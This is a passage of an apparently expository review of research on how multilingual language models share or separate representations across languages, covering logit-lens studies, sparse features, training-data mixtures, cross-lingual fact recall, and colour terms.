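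To separate the explanations, Jermyn and Gurnee compared the first sentences of English and French versions of a paragraph, and then the last sentences. Last sentences are not longer than first ones on average, so random activity should affect both equally. The last sentences usually overlapped more than the first, but for unrelated paragraphs, the first sentences overlapped more. Random activity would not produce these opposite results, but a model that builds up a representation of the paragraph's subject would, because its states should become more like those for a translation and less like those for a text on another subject.

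Jermyn and Gurnee ask readers to treat the result like a colleague's preliminary experiment. The result supports the idea that the overlap reflects meaning, but it also makes single percentages hard to compare between studies. For example, Karne counted features at the last token of a sentence, while Lindsey and colleagues counted features active anywhere in a paragraph.

### Larger models that lean towards the prompt's language

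*Understanding Cross-Lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models* (Lim, Aji and Cohn, 2025) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion about size. The study tested three sizes of Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and three of Qwen 2.5 (3, 7 and 32 billion) on multiple-choice questions from three tests, one of which covers 122 languages.

At every fourth layer, the researchers used the logit lens to find the probability of each answer choice, written out in the language of the prompt and again in English. They then calculated

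log [P(answers in the prompt's language) / P(answers in English)].

A positive value means the layer leans towards the prompt's language, and a negative value means it leans towards English. In the two smaller Gemma models and the smallest Qwen, the middle layers leaned towards English, while the earliest and latest layers leaned towards the prompt's language. In the largest Gemma, the layers from 22 onwards leaned towards the prompt's language, and the two larger Qwen models showed a similar tendency.

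Lim and colleagues also plotted the states for 50 questions in several languages, along the directions in which they varied most. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, the languages mostly overlapped between layers 18 and 38. In the 27-billion-parameter model, they overlapped only partly between layers 14 and 26 and then formed tight, separate clusters. The researchers conclude that, as the capacity argument predicts, smaller models have to work in a shared space close to English, while larger ones have enough parameters to store and retrieve knowledge in individual languages.

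The logit-lens result is weaker evidence for separate knowledge than it seems. The prompts list the answer choices in the prompt's language but not in English, so a model could raise the log ratio just by getting better at copying. The plots show that language accounts for much of the variation between states, but the states could still share most of their content, as with the sentence averages that Martins and Dunn compared.

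The two studies therefore measure different things. Lindsey and colleagues counted how many features a text and its translation have in common, while Lim and colleagues measured which language's words a state favours. The larger model in the invented example could produce both results. It shares 67% of its features between English and Chinese, but the feature for Chinese text is also active on the Chinese version. If that feature raises the scores of Chinese words, the logit lens will favour Chinese. The smaller model shares only 25%, but the lens could still favour English if the model's language features have little effect on the output until the last layers.

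Other results from Lim and colleagues do suggest that the lean affects a model's answers. They measured consistency by how similarly a model ranked the same answer choices in different languages. In most of their tests, the languages in which a model leaned furthest from English were also the least consistent with other languages. On the 122-language test, the correlation between lean and consistency weakened with size in Qwen, from −0.4 in the smallest model to −0.2 and then 0. On a test of common sense in ten languages, it was −0.9 at all three sizes. A language with little training data could have both a strong lean and poor answers, so the correlation does not show that one causes the other.

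The researchers then steered the models towards English. For each language, they took the average difference between the model's states for English questions and for the same questions in that language, and added a multiple of it to the state at the last token. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, this raised accuracy and brought the answers closer to those in English, with the best results at two to three times the average difference. Steering away from English made the answers worse. Steering towards English helped larger models less, and in the largest Qwen it sometimes made answers more consistent but less accurate. This fits the view that larger models depend less on a space close to English, but Lim and colleagues point out that these models may also have had fewer errors left to correct.

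The simple prediction that sharing falls with size therefore has mixed support. One difficulty is that larger models usually learn more, so *k* grows with the number of parameters, and larger models may be just as short of space as smaller ones. A proper test would compare models of different sizes trained on the same text, using feature dictionaries of similar quality and the same paragraphs for every model.

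### Training with less English, or none

Researchers have controlled the training mixture more carefully than model size. For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained four 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters each. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the training text, and German, French, Arabic and Chinese split the rest equally. They trained a fifth model on only those four languages, 25% each. All the models used tokenizers built from equal amounts of each language, so an English-heavy vocabulary would not distort the comparison.

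In every training mixture, features in the middle layers were, on average, the most evenly active across languages. In the model trained without English, this evenness also rose and then fell across the layers, peaking in layers 5 and 6. Sharing therefore does not depend on English, or on having one dominant language.

Depth did make a difference. In 4-layer models trained on simple children's stories, all the layers had similar scores. K and colleagues also found in 2020 that a network's depth mattered for transfer between languages. A very shallow model may not have enough layers to convert each language into a shared form and back.

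The result is strong evidence against the idea that models share features only because they translate into English. It is weaker evidence against pivots in general, because the score does not distinguish a pivot from an interlingua. If a model converted all its input to French, its features for French words would be active on texts in every language and would get the highest possible score. But there is no obvious reason why training on equal amounts of four languages would produce a French pivot.

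Attribution graphs for individual sentences similarly showed groups of features in the middle layers that were active in several languages for words with clear content, such as names of seasons or the opposite of "men". Most of the features for prepositions and similar words were specific to one language. Schut and colleagues had found the same division in logit-lens readings, where nouns and verbs often appeared in English first and prepositions rarely did.

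The models relied on a small number of features in the last layers to choose an output language. Some of these were active on at least half of all tokens in their language. When the researchers switched off one language's late features and added another's, the right answer in the new language ranked much higher among possible next tokens, but it usually reached the top only with further changes or a search for the best intervention strength. Languages that dominated the training data had fewer of these features, as one would expect if the model writes in them by default.

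One set of figures in the study is inconsistent with the study's definitions. The study reports that 77–84% of the features specific to another language were also specific to English, and that this share rose as the proportion of English increased. It defines a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the passages that activate it are in that language. A feature could be specific to both French and English only if exactly half of those passages were in each language, which should be rare. The figures are therefore not reliable evidence that English draws other languages towards it.

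### Why shared features do not bring equal performance

All these models still did better in English, even when English made up only a fifth of their training text. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues attribute this to weak connections into and out of the shared features. When asked for the opposite of "men", a model could use features that connect men with women, or just copy "men" from the question. In the model trained on 90% English, the men-and-women features were missing from the Arabic graph, and the model failed. They appeared in Arabic once the English share fell to 50%. Strengthening those features and weakening the ones for copying produced the right Arabic answer.

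The researchers tried many intervention strengths and chose the best, so the result shows that the features can produce the answer, but not that the model failed only because they were missing. The mixtures with less English also had more Arabic. Each model trained on about 3.55 billion tokens, of which Arabic made up roughly 90 million in the 90% English mixture and 710 million in the 20% mixture. Arabic may have improved because there was more of it, not because there was less English.

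Tokenization put Arabic at a further disadvantage. Although the tokenizer was trained on equal amounts of each language, it used an average of 1.97 tokens per Arabic word and 1.53 per English word. It also split Arabic words in less useful places. The researchers counted 89% of the Arabic fragments as meaningless, compared with 58% of the English ones. The first few layers had to reassemble the words before connecting them to shared features, and the resulting signal was weaker.

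To find out what the models lacked, the researchers trained them further in Arabic, German or Chinese and compared the features before and after. The features in the last layers changed most, and the ones that changed became stronger and raised the scores of words in the new language more. The middle layers changed less, which suggests that the shared features were already adequate and that the main weakness was in turning them into words.

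*Alignment without Transfer* (2026) also supports the point about tokens. It compares models whose tokenizers all have 64,000 entries but divide them among different numbers of languages. Translations had more similar states in the early and middle layers when the vocabulary was built for five languages than when it was built for 419. This difference appeared within the first 2 to 5 billion training tokens and lasted until training ended at 30 billion. With the five-language vocabulary, the answers to factual questions also appeared in earlier layers under the logit lens. A model with more suitable tokens seems to reach the shared representation in earlier layers because it has fewer words to reassemble.

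### Sharing over the course of training

The capacity argument also predicts that models form separate representations first and shared ones later. Riemenschneider and Frank looked for this order in training checkpoints of the 560-million and 7-billion-parameter versions of BLOOM, and in a smaller model they trained on equal amounts of text in each of 16 languages.

They first trained classifiers to identify the language from the model's state at a single token. After 1,000 training steps, the classifiers did well at every layer of the smaller BLOOM model. After 400,000 steps, accuracy was only 57% at the first layer, peaked around layer 5, fell until layer 14 and recovered towards the final layer. The middle layers had lost some of the information that identifies the language.

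The researchers then looked for neurons that respond to particular concepts. For each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" or "joy", they collected English sentences with and without the concept and translated them into other languages. For each language, they ranked the neurons by how well their activity predicted that the concept was present. By the end of training, about a sixth of the top 500 neurons for a concept were the same in any two languages. The model has around 100,000 such neurons, so two random sets of 500 would have only two or three in common. The shared neurons were concentrated in the middle layers and had been much rarer early in training.

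Riemenschneider and Frank tested how the neurons' role changed during training. They used only Spanish sentences to choose the top 500 neurons for "earthquake", set those neurons to their typical values, and let the model write without a prompt. After 10,000 training steps, the model wrote about earthquakes in Spanish. After 400,000 steps, it still wrote about earthquakes, but mostly in English. By then the neurons represented the subject but did not determine the language, so the model used the most common language in its training data. When they chose the neurons using Swahili sentences, the model never wrote a notable amount of Swahili.

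In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) found a similar order in a Japanese–English model with 1.8 billion parameters. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of six copies of the model, saved between training steps 10 and 988,240. At first, most features were active in both languages, but on apparently random tokens. By step 10,000, many responded to a single word in one language, such as "known" or 設備 ("equipment"). In the final copy, more features were again active in both languages, but they now responded to something recognisable, such as passages that define a term. Counting only how many languages activate a feature can therefore be misleading, since an almost untrained model can score highly on that measure.

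Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) did not find a clear separate stage. *When Meanings Meet* applied the averaging method of Dumas and colleagues to 26 saved copies of EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on European languages. They averaged the states for a word such as "mill" over dozens of language pairs, then patched the result into a prompt that asked for a translation of another word, such as "skirt". They left English and both languages of the target prompt out of the average. This avoids a weakness in the original test, where Chinese was in both the average and the target prompt.

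From early in training, the model translated "mill" about as well from the patched average as from an ordinary prompt, or better. The researchers also tried states from prompts that only copied an English word. These worked better early in training when the output was English, but the average without English worked equally well or better when the output was Chinese or Russian. If the shared representation consisted of English words, we would expect the English prompts to work at least as well in every case. The comparison is not quite even, though, because averaging over so many language pairs also removes noise.

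The results may differ because some studies covered earlier points in training than others. In the Japanese–English model, step 10,000 is about 1% of the way through training. If EuroLLM's 26 copies are evenly spaced, they are about 4% of training apart, so a short separate stage could have ended before the first copy was saved. Körner and colleagues also used whole states, while the other studies used single neurons or dictionary features. They repeated part of their experiment on OLMo-2 and Apertus, whose probe readings developed very differently during training, and report that their findings may hold for those models too.

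Körner and colleagues checked the translations by hand and found that some of the apparent improvement came from the model choosing a different meaning. French *avocat* can mean "lawyer" or "avocado". The model normally translated it as "avocado", but with the averaged state it wrote "attorney", which the test counted as correct. Averaging had removed an ambiguity that exists in French but not in most of the other languages. This supports the idea that the average represents a meaning rather than a word in any one language, but it also shows that higher scores do not always mean better translation.

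Shared representations also seem to help a model use facts across languages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) tracks facts that are rare in a given language's training text. When the model could recall such a fact in that language, its internal states for the fact were more similar to those for the English version than when it could not. This fits the idea that sharing makes up for a shortage of data. If so, sharing would remain useful even in a model with ample capacity.

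Researchers disagree about how much translated text contributes to sharing. In the last tenth of EuroLLM's training, its developers replaced translations mostly to and from English with translations among many languages. Word translation improved, especially for languages with less data, and Körner and colleagues suggest that the new translations were responsible. But the developers also added much more high-quality text at the same time. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) compares models trained with different amounts of translated text. Translations seemed to speed up sharing in the first 20,000 steps, but sharing appeared early in all the models, with no clear link to the amount of translation. The number of neurons specific to one language also grew during training, so specialisation and sharing can increase together.

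## What models write and answer in different languages

Researchers can also look for shared representations without examining a model's internals, by asking it the same question in different languages. If the model keeps its facts in one shared store, a fact it learned in English should also be available in Swahili. But the model still has to retrieve the fact when asked in Swahili and express the answer in Swahili. The answers are therefore weak evidence for or against a shared store, because a model that has one can fail at either step, and a model without one may have learned the fact separately in both languages.

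### Facts taught only in English

In *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs*, Lasik, Dušek and Lango (2026) avoided the second problem by inventing facts. They made up 400 people with Polish names and gave each a birth date, a death date and a city. They trained models on questions and answers about all 400 in English and about half of them in a second language, then asked about the other half in the second language. For comparison, they also tested the models on real people.

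| Language | Real facts known in English that Llama 3 8B also got right in this language | Invented facts that Llama 3 8B got right in this language |
|---|---|---|
| French | 94% | 47% |
| Italian | 90% | 46% |
| Polish | 92% | 28% |
| Chinese | 94% | 27% |
| Japanese | 94% | 15% |

The large difference suggests that much of the apparent consistency on real facts comes from the model having seen them in several languages. However, a model may store facts from a short round of extra training differently from facts in its original training. The language also matters. A version of the model with further training on Polish text got 42% of the invented facts right in Polish, up from 28%.

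*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes a similar test with real facts. The researchers left Persian text about the subjects of their questions out of the training data, so the model could learn about them only in other languages. The model scored 39.9% on transfer from English to Persian, compared with a floor of 26.0% for a model without that knowledge. Some facts transferred between languages, but most did not. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) also reports unstable answers across languages in four larger open models, including Llama 4 Maverick.

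### Failures of recall and conversion

Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, used the logit lens to study questions that Llama 2 and a small BLOOM model answered correctly only in English. In other languages, the right answer typically rose in the middle layers, and a wrong one overtook it in the last few. For example, when they asked Llama 2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, its middle layers decoded to "Ottawa", but it answered 多伦多 ("Toronto"). Replacing the last few layers with a linear function fitted to correct answers raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM.

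Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, found that recall was the bigger problem in Llama 3.2 3B. In 21.7% of the errors, the right English answer appeared around layer 21 but the model did not convert it correctly. In the other 78.3%, the right answer never ranked first in either language. The two studies disagree partly because they counted different errors. Wang and colleagues looked at facts the model knew in English, while Lu and colleagues counted every error, including any on facts the model did not know. Both also relied on the logit lens, which can miss a fact the model recalled in a form other than an English word.

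Missing vocabulary does not fully explain the failed conversions. Llama 3.2 answered only 21.3% of the questions correctly, but it could translate 56.1% of the answers when asked to. Lu and colleagues computed the average difference between the model's internal states for translation prompts and for factual questions, then added it at layer 21. The share of correct English answers that the model converted correctly rose from 39.6% to 67.7%.

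*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) looked for knowledge in models' hidden states without decoding them into words. Eight models judged 1,500 claims as true or false in eight languages. A small Llama model scored an AUROC of 0.857 in English but only 0.523 in Arabic, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Yet a simple classifier using the same model's hidden states scored 0.871 on the Arabic claims. Across all eight models, the paper attributes slightly more than half of the gap between English and other languages to weaker information in the hidden states, and the rest to the models' failure to use information that was there.

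Shifting and rotating the Arabic states to line up with the English ones, in at most three layers, recovered much of the unused information. The small model's Arabic score rose to 0.841. A rotation preserves the distances between states, so it cannot add information about which claims are true.

For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that true and false claims have the states (2, 0) and (−2, 0) in English, but (0, 2) and (0, −2) in Arabic. If the later layers read only the first number, they can tell the English claims apart but not the Arabic ones. Rotating the Arabic states a quarter turn clockwise matches them to the English states, so the later layers can tell the Arabic claims apart too. The small model therefore seems to have represented truth in different directions in the two languages, which is evidence against a fully language-independent feature for truth in those layers.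 The model could still have retrieved the fact from a store that both languages share.

### The same knowledge with less certainty

A model can also give different answers because it is less certain in one language. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and in English the model gives the correct one a score of 2 and the others 0. The softmax turns these scores into a 79% probability for the correct answer. If the scores in Swahili are half as large, that probability is only 58%. The correct answer is still the most likely one in both languages, but an answer sampled from these probabilities is wrong about twice as often in Swahili.

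Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, tested this explanation by sampling ten responses to each question. Combining more responses should bring the answers in two languages closer together if the most common answer is the same in both, but not otherwise. They tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly on facts from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language. With one response per question, GPT-5 was right in both the original language and another one in 51% of cases.

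Combining responses brought the languages closer in every model. The researchers estimate that lower certainty, rather than a different preferred answer, accounts for about 90% of cases on the Wikipedia questions and 95% on a multiple-choice test. The first figure is less direct because they averaged numerical representations of the written answers instead of counting votes. Averages can also agree when the model has not stored the fact. For example, a model that identifies a name only as that of a modern organisation will give founding dates near the right one. Still, the results suggest that many wrong answers come from a weak signal rather than separate stores of knowledge for each language. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) similarly reports that answers vary more from run to run in languages with less training data.

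Names seem to be a common weak point. When Piratla and colleagues kept the names from the original question in its translation, 60–70% of the gap between languages disappeared in the Gemini 2.0 models they tested. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that adding a subject's English name to a question also improves accuracy and consistency. The English name could start a computation in English or just be the name that most reliably activates a shared concept.

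Training can also improve consistency. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with rewards pooled across languages. Recall improved even in languages not included in this training, and the models' internal processing appeared to become less specialised by language.

### Agents that write their reasoning in English

English is much easier to find in what models write. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026) tested eight models on the same tasks in up to 41 languages. Acting as agents, the models wrote a thought and then chose one of five tools, such as a translator or a calculator. The researchers recorded the choices without running the tools.

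Even when the prompt was in an Indian script such as Devanagari or Tamil, about 99% of the reasoning text was ASCII (unaccented Latin letters, digits and common symbols). Hindi written in Latin letters would also count as ASCII, but the models seem to have been using English, because the translator was their most common tool on all five sets of tasks adapted from public tests.

The researchers then told two models to write their thoughts in the language of the task. When that language had a non-Latin script, Gemma 3 27B used such a script in 0.79% of runs, and Sarvam-M, a model specialised for Indian languages, did so in 0.08%. The researchers treat the manipulation as failed, because the experiment could not show what reasoning in another language would have changed.

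They also tested whether translating into English affected what the agents did. When they removed the translator, the three models that had used it most each produced less similar sequences of actions across languages, after adjusting for sequence length. Translating into English therefore seems to make these agents behave more consistently across languages.

The sequences still differed considerably between languages. Mukherjee and colleagues divided the agreement between languages by the agreement between two runs in the same language. With random sampling turned off, the result was 71–73% in four large models. These figures are inflated because even sequences for unrelated tasks agree more than half the time. Correcting for this reduces them to roughly a fifth of their original values.

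None of this shows that the hidden states are English. Every word a model writes becomes part of its input, so after it writes an English sentence, its next hidden states depend partly on English text. Those states could decode to English under any of the three hypotheses about the middle layers, even if the model could have processed the Hindi prompt without English. A model with an interlingua might write in English because most of its training examples of reasoning were in English. Making a model write in Hindi would not remove any English from its hidden states.

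### Making models reason in other languages

To make a model reason in a particular language, starting its reasoning in that language works better than instructing it to. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) began the model's reasoning with a translation of "Okay, the user is asking", and the model usually continued in the language of the translation. They tested three Qwen3 models and a DeepSeek model on open-ended English questions, with reasoning in 15 languages and final answers always in English.

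Reasoning in another language made the answers more varied. Among 15 answers to the same question, the share that were distinct rose by an average of 5.3 to 7.7 percentage points, depending on the model. The smallest Qwen3 model went from about 4.3 distinct answers to 5.4. Average quality, as graded by another model on a 100-point scale, fell by about 1 to 2 points. Mixing several reasoning languages increased the variety further.

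In the smallest Qwen3 model, the average states for different reasoning languages occupied separate regions, even in the middle layers. Answers also tended to be more varied when the reasoning language's states were further from those for English. Xu and Zhang suggest that these regions help the model give answers other than its usual English ones. But averaging over tokens exaggerates differences between languages, as it did in Martins and Dunn's study, so the separation does not show that the model uses different concepts. Lower certainty could also make the answers more varied, as in the example with the halved scores.

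Models often do worse at mathematics in languages other than English, and several training methods try to correct this by rewarding reasoning that resembles English reasoning. In *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026) tested whether such reasoning is more accurate, using four models and ten languages. It usually was, but the strength of the link varied between languages. Some of the other features they measured, which included self-checking and planning, had opposite effects in different languages. When they chose the best of 32 attempts at each problem, similarity in meaning to the English reasoning was a competitive criterion but not always the best.

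### Answers that form before the model writes them

A model may reach an answer before it has written out the reasoning. To find out how early this happens, Liu and colleagues tested three DeepSeek reasoning models on 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and made them reason in the language of the problem. They cut off the written reasoning at different points, from 0% to 100% of its steps, and asked for the answer immediately.

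Some correct answers had already appeared in the visible text, so the model could simply copy them. To exclude these, the researchers calculated

hidden-reasoning score = average over cut-offs of [accuracy × (1 − share of correct answers already written)].

If 60% of answers are correct at one cut-off and 10% of those correct answers are already in the text, that cut-off contributes 0.54. The table shows results for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters.

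| Language | Average accuracy over all cut-offs | Hidden-reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Thai | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Telugu | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 |

In English, French and Chinese, about a fifth of the answers were right before the model had written any reasoning. In Swahili and Telugu, correct answers were much rarer when the reasoning was cut off early. This could be because the problems were also in those languages and the model understood them less well. On harder competition problems, correct early answers almost disappeared in every language.

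Some of the early answers came from memory. When the researchers changed a number in problems that a model had solved without writing any reasoning, it still gave the old answer about 30% of the time. That figure may slightly overstate memorisation, because the edit left the right answer unchanged in about a tenth of the problems.

Liu and colleagues then used the logit lens to follow the rank of the correct answer through the layers. The rank followed much the same curve in every language, even where accuracy was low. Because the answers were numbers written with the same digits in every language, a bias towards English words cannot explain the similarity, but the curves also do not show whether the model was working in English.

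The researchers argue for an English-centred process from a separate comparison of hidden states. The states for languages with plenty of training data, such as German and Chinese, were more similar to the English states than those for Swahili and Telugu. German states stayed close to English even when the answer was wrong, so the similarity did not come only from reaching the same answer. Thai states were closer to English when the answer was right.

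The researchers also compared each language's similarity to English with its average similarity to the other languages, and found that German was more similar to English. But that average includes Swahili and Telugu, which would lower it even if German were as similar to French as to English. The result is good evidence that well-resourced languages share a process, but weaker evidence that English is at its centre.

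### Tone and character

Models also treat users differently depending on the language. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, covers 309,815 conversations, across 20 languages, in which users gave Claude a subjective task. Claude labelled the values each response expressed, and the researchers reduced these labels to four scales, which together captured 15% of the variation.

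Some of the largest differences were on the scale from warmth to rigour. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it used more polite language, humour and praise for the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, but Claude's labels could be less consistent in some languages. They do not know what caused the differences, but suggest that the amount and type of training data may have contributed.

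A model's answers can differ in tone between languages but express similar opinions. The magazine The Argument asked several models questions from a global values survey in six languages, and the answers were mostly liberal and secular in all six. In every language, for example, the models strongly disagreed with putting a son's education before a daughter's.

A difference in tone doesn't rule out shared concepts either. A model could have one feature for warmth that activates more strongly in Hindi than in Russian, perhaps because the Hindi text in its training was more polite. Testing this requires looking at the model's hidden states.

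In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) compared how Qwen3-32B represents the helpful character that a chatbot normally adopts in 31 languages. In each language, they subtracted the model's average state while it played other characters from its average state while it answered normally. The cosine similarity between the resulting directions and the English one averaged 0.74, ranging from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish.

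Measurement error explains little of the difference for Swahili. Two separate estimates of the direction had a similarity of 0.97 in English and 0.89 in Swahili. If the true directions were identical, errors of that size would lower the similarity between the English and Swahili estimates only to about 0.93. But GPT-5.6 Sol translated the prompts and no person checked the translations, so translation errors may explain some of the difference.

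Similarity to English generally rose with a language's share of web pages. Chinese, one of the most common languages online, was an exception at 0.62. The researchers suggest that Qwen's Chinese training may have produced a somewhat different character, for example one that puts more weight on following rules.

The directions still had much in common. When the researchers broke them down with the J-lens, the first word selected was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages. In nine languages, they also prompted the model to play a harmful character and used the directions to steer it. Steering away from the normal character made harmful answers more common, and each language's own direction increased them by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English direction did. The model's character therefore seems to be partly shared between languages.

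## Whether shared features are human concepts

Suppose that one feature responds to "big", *grand* and 大, and that a model uses it to answer questions about size in English, French and Chinese. It is tempting to say that the feature is the concept of bigness that speakers of those languages share. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The feature responds to the same content in every language.
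2. Later layers use the feature as that content.
3. What stays the same when people translate a text is its meaning.
4. That meaning is a concept that people have.

A feature is a human concept in a weak sense if it represents a category that people also use. In a stronger sense, it must also have the connections that the concept has in human thought. A person's concept of a spider, for example, includes what spiders look like and lets the person recognise one and expect it to have eight legs. Most experiments on shared features test only for the weak sense.

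### Behaviour beyond translation pairs

Researchers usually find shared features by comparing translations, which leaves open how a feature behaves on other text. The Chinese word 大 has a wider range than "big". Heavy rain is 大雨, literally "big rain", and a loud voice is 大声, "big voice". At least three different features would respond to a big house in both languages:

| Text | Feature for physical size | Feature for a high degree of anything | Feature for the words "big" and 大 |
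|---|---|---|---|
| "big house", 大房子 | Active | Active | Active |
| "heavy rain" | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| 大雨 ("heavy rain") | Inactive | Active | Active |

Physical size and high degree are both language-independent, but they are different concepts. A test that uses only houses, dogs and trees cannot distinguish a feature for one from a feature for the other.

One reply is that people are no easier to interpret. Someone who has heard a child use "big" only for houses doesn't know what the child means by it and has to keep listening. Researchers can likewise test a feature on more varied text. However, Karne's results for Cyrillic Serbian suggest that the first premise is only partly true.

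The antonym swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku showed that later layers use some features as the content they seem to represent. But a concept should be useful for many purposes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers took prompts about different facts, such as France's capital, main language and continent, and in every prompt they swapped the J-lens direction for "France" with the one for "China". The model then gave China's capital, language and continent.

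Across countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 such swaps made the expected answer the most likely one, and 101 did when the swaps were twice as strong. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other form, or its representation of them may not line up with the directions for number words. A single direction can therefore serve several computations, as a concept would, but the evidence is much stronger for some concepts than for others. The example prompts were all in English, and repeating the swaps in other languages would show whether the same direction works across languages.

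### What translations have in common

Besides meaning, a text and its translation usually share a topic, tone, genre and names, and mention things in much the same order. A feature that responds to legal documents in six languages is language-independent, but it need not represent any concept that the documents express.

Translations can also share only part of their meaning, because words for the same thing can have different connections to other words. *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* points out that the word for "rose" suggests romance in some languages but not in others.

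Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, measured such connections for 196 basic concepts in 81 languages. They took vectors for single words from two older multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R. For each language, they ranked all pairs of concepts by how similar the vectors were, then compared the rankings of two languages:

dissimilarity = 1 − rank correlation.

Identical rankings would score 0 and unrelated rankings 1. The average was 0.910 in mBERT and 0.932 in XLM-R, which means correlations of 0.09 and 0.07. Rankings were more similar across languages for a group of concepts that included colours, numerals, time and tools than for nature and motion. For every group, they were more similar than when the researchers shuffled the concept labels.

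The low correlations do not show that speakers of different languages have almost unrelated concepts, because the researchers gave the models words without context and used the last layer, where multilingual models tend to be more specific to one language. Less closely related languages also had less similar rankings, but the study measured relatedness by word forms. Since related languages often spell words alike, some of the agreement between them could come from spelling. The study does show that a model's vectors for translation equivalents can have different neighbours, which a test on translation pairs would not detect.

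Concepts may also differ between speakers of different languages, so a shared feature may have no single human concept to match. According to *Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025), researchers have widely rejected the strong form of linguistic relativity, in which language determines thought. A weaker form, in which language influences thought, has substantial support from experiments on colour, time and causality. If the weaker form is right, a feature that is the same in every language may represent only what the speakers' concepts have in common. Such a feature could be a human concept in a loose sense without exactly matching the concept that any group of speakers uses.

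### Groupings that suit prediction

A language model learns whatever helps it predict text, and the most useful groupings may not be ones that people make. Colour is a good test because researchers know a lot about which colours look alike to people, while a model trained only on text receives no visual input.

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, studied five text-only models and one also trained on images. They used colour descriptions that people had written in ten languages, such as "dark green" and Spanish *verde oscuro*. For each layer, they made a table of how similar the model's states were for every pair of descriptions. They compared this table with the table for matching colours in another language, and with one based on CIE-LAB, a colour space in which distances approximate the differences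 people see. They scored each comparison, and a score of 1 means the two tables have the same pattern.

Agreement between languages averaged 0.56–0.71 at the input, depending on the model, and 0.29–0.56 at the last layer. Agreement with human colour vision was mostly between 0 and 0.2. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a partly universal geometry of colour language, not of colour perception. If so, many languages can share a representation because people write about colours in similar ways, without that representation reflecting how colours look.

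In Gemma-2-9B, agreement fell from 0.62 at the input to 0.13 in the middle and rose to 0.47 at the end, the opposite of what most feature studies would lead us to expect. Agreement may be high at the input because the model has not yet combined the words of a description. "Dark green" and "light green" have similar vectors because both contain "green", and their Spanish equivalents are similar because both contain *verde*, so the same pattern appears in both languages before any processing.

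The low scores also understate how much colour information the models contain. Some people described a colour as "shark skin", a phrase that a model could reasonably represent near other phrases about animals. At the best layer, descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "red", matched human vision three to four times as well as descriptions without one. A simple classifier using layer 6 of Mistral-7B could also tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy. The models therefore have features for at least some human colour categories, but the overall arrangement of their states does not follow human vision closely.

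### Two Russian words for blue

Languages also divide colours differently. *Modeling Color Terminology Across Thousands of Languages* (2019) gives the example of Russian, which has *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. English speakers can say "light blue", but linguists don't count that as a basic colour term because it is two words.

A model could handle the Russian words *goluboy* (light blue) and *siniy* (dark blue) in three ways. If it used English as a pivot, it would convert both to "blue". If it used a human interlingua, it would represent blueness and lightness, and choose the Russian word by lightness, as speakers do. If it used a code of its own, it could separate the words by something else that predicts them well, such as the kind of object being described. For example, if Russian texts mostly used *goluboy* for skies and *siniy* for clothes, a feature for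 clothes would usually be enough to choose the right word.

An invented example shows when the difference would matter. Each vector has three components, for blue, for light (positive) or dark (negative), and for sky (positive) or clothes (negative). The rows of the unembedding are:

- human interlingua: *goluboy* = (1, 1, 0) and *siniy* = (1, −1, 0)
- model-specific code: *goluboy* = (1, 0.2, 1) and *siniy* = (1, −0.2, −1).

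| What the text describes | State | Scores with the human interlingua | Scores with the model-specific code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pale blue sky | (2, 1, 1) | *goluboy* 3.0, *siniy* 1.0 | *goluboy* 3.2, *siniy* 0.8 |
| A pale blue suit | (2, 1, −1) | *goluboy* 3.0, *siniy* 1.0 | *goluboy* 1.2, *siniy* 2.8 |

Both models give the right word for the sky. Only the unusual combination, a pale suit, shows that the second model relies on the wrong property. If a model reduced both descriptions to the English word "blue", its state would be (2, 0, 0), and both Russian words would score 2.0 in either code. The model would have to recover the lightness from elsewhere in the text.

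Researchers could look for these differences in real models:

| Test | English pivot | Human interlingua | Model-specific code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare middle-layer states for the two Russian words | Nearly the same | Different in lightness | Different in whatever predicts the words |
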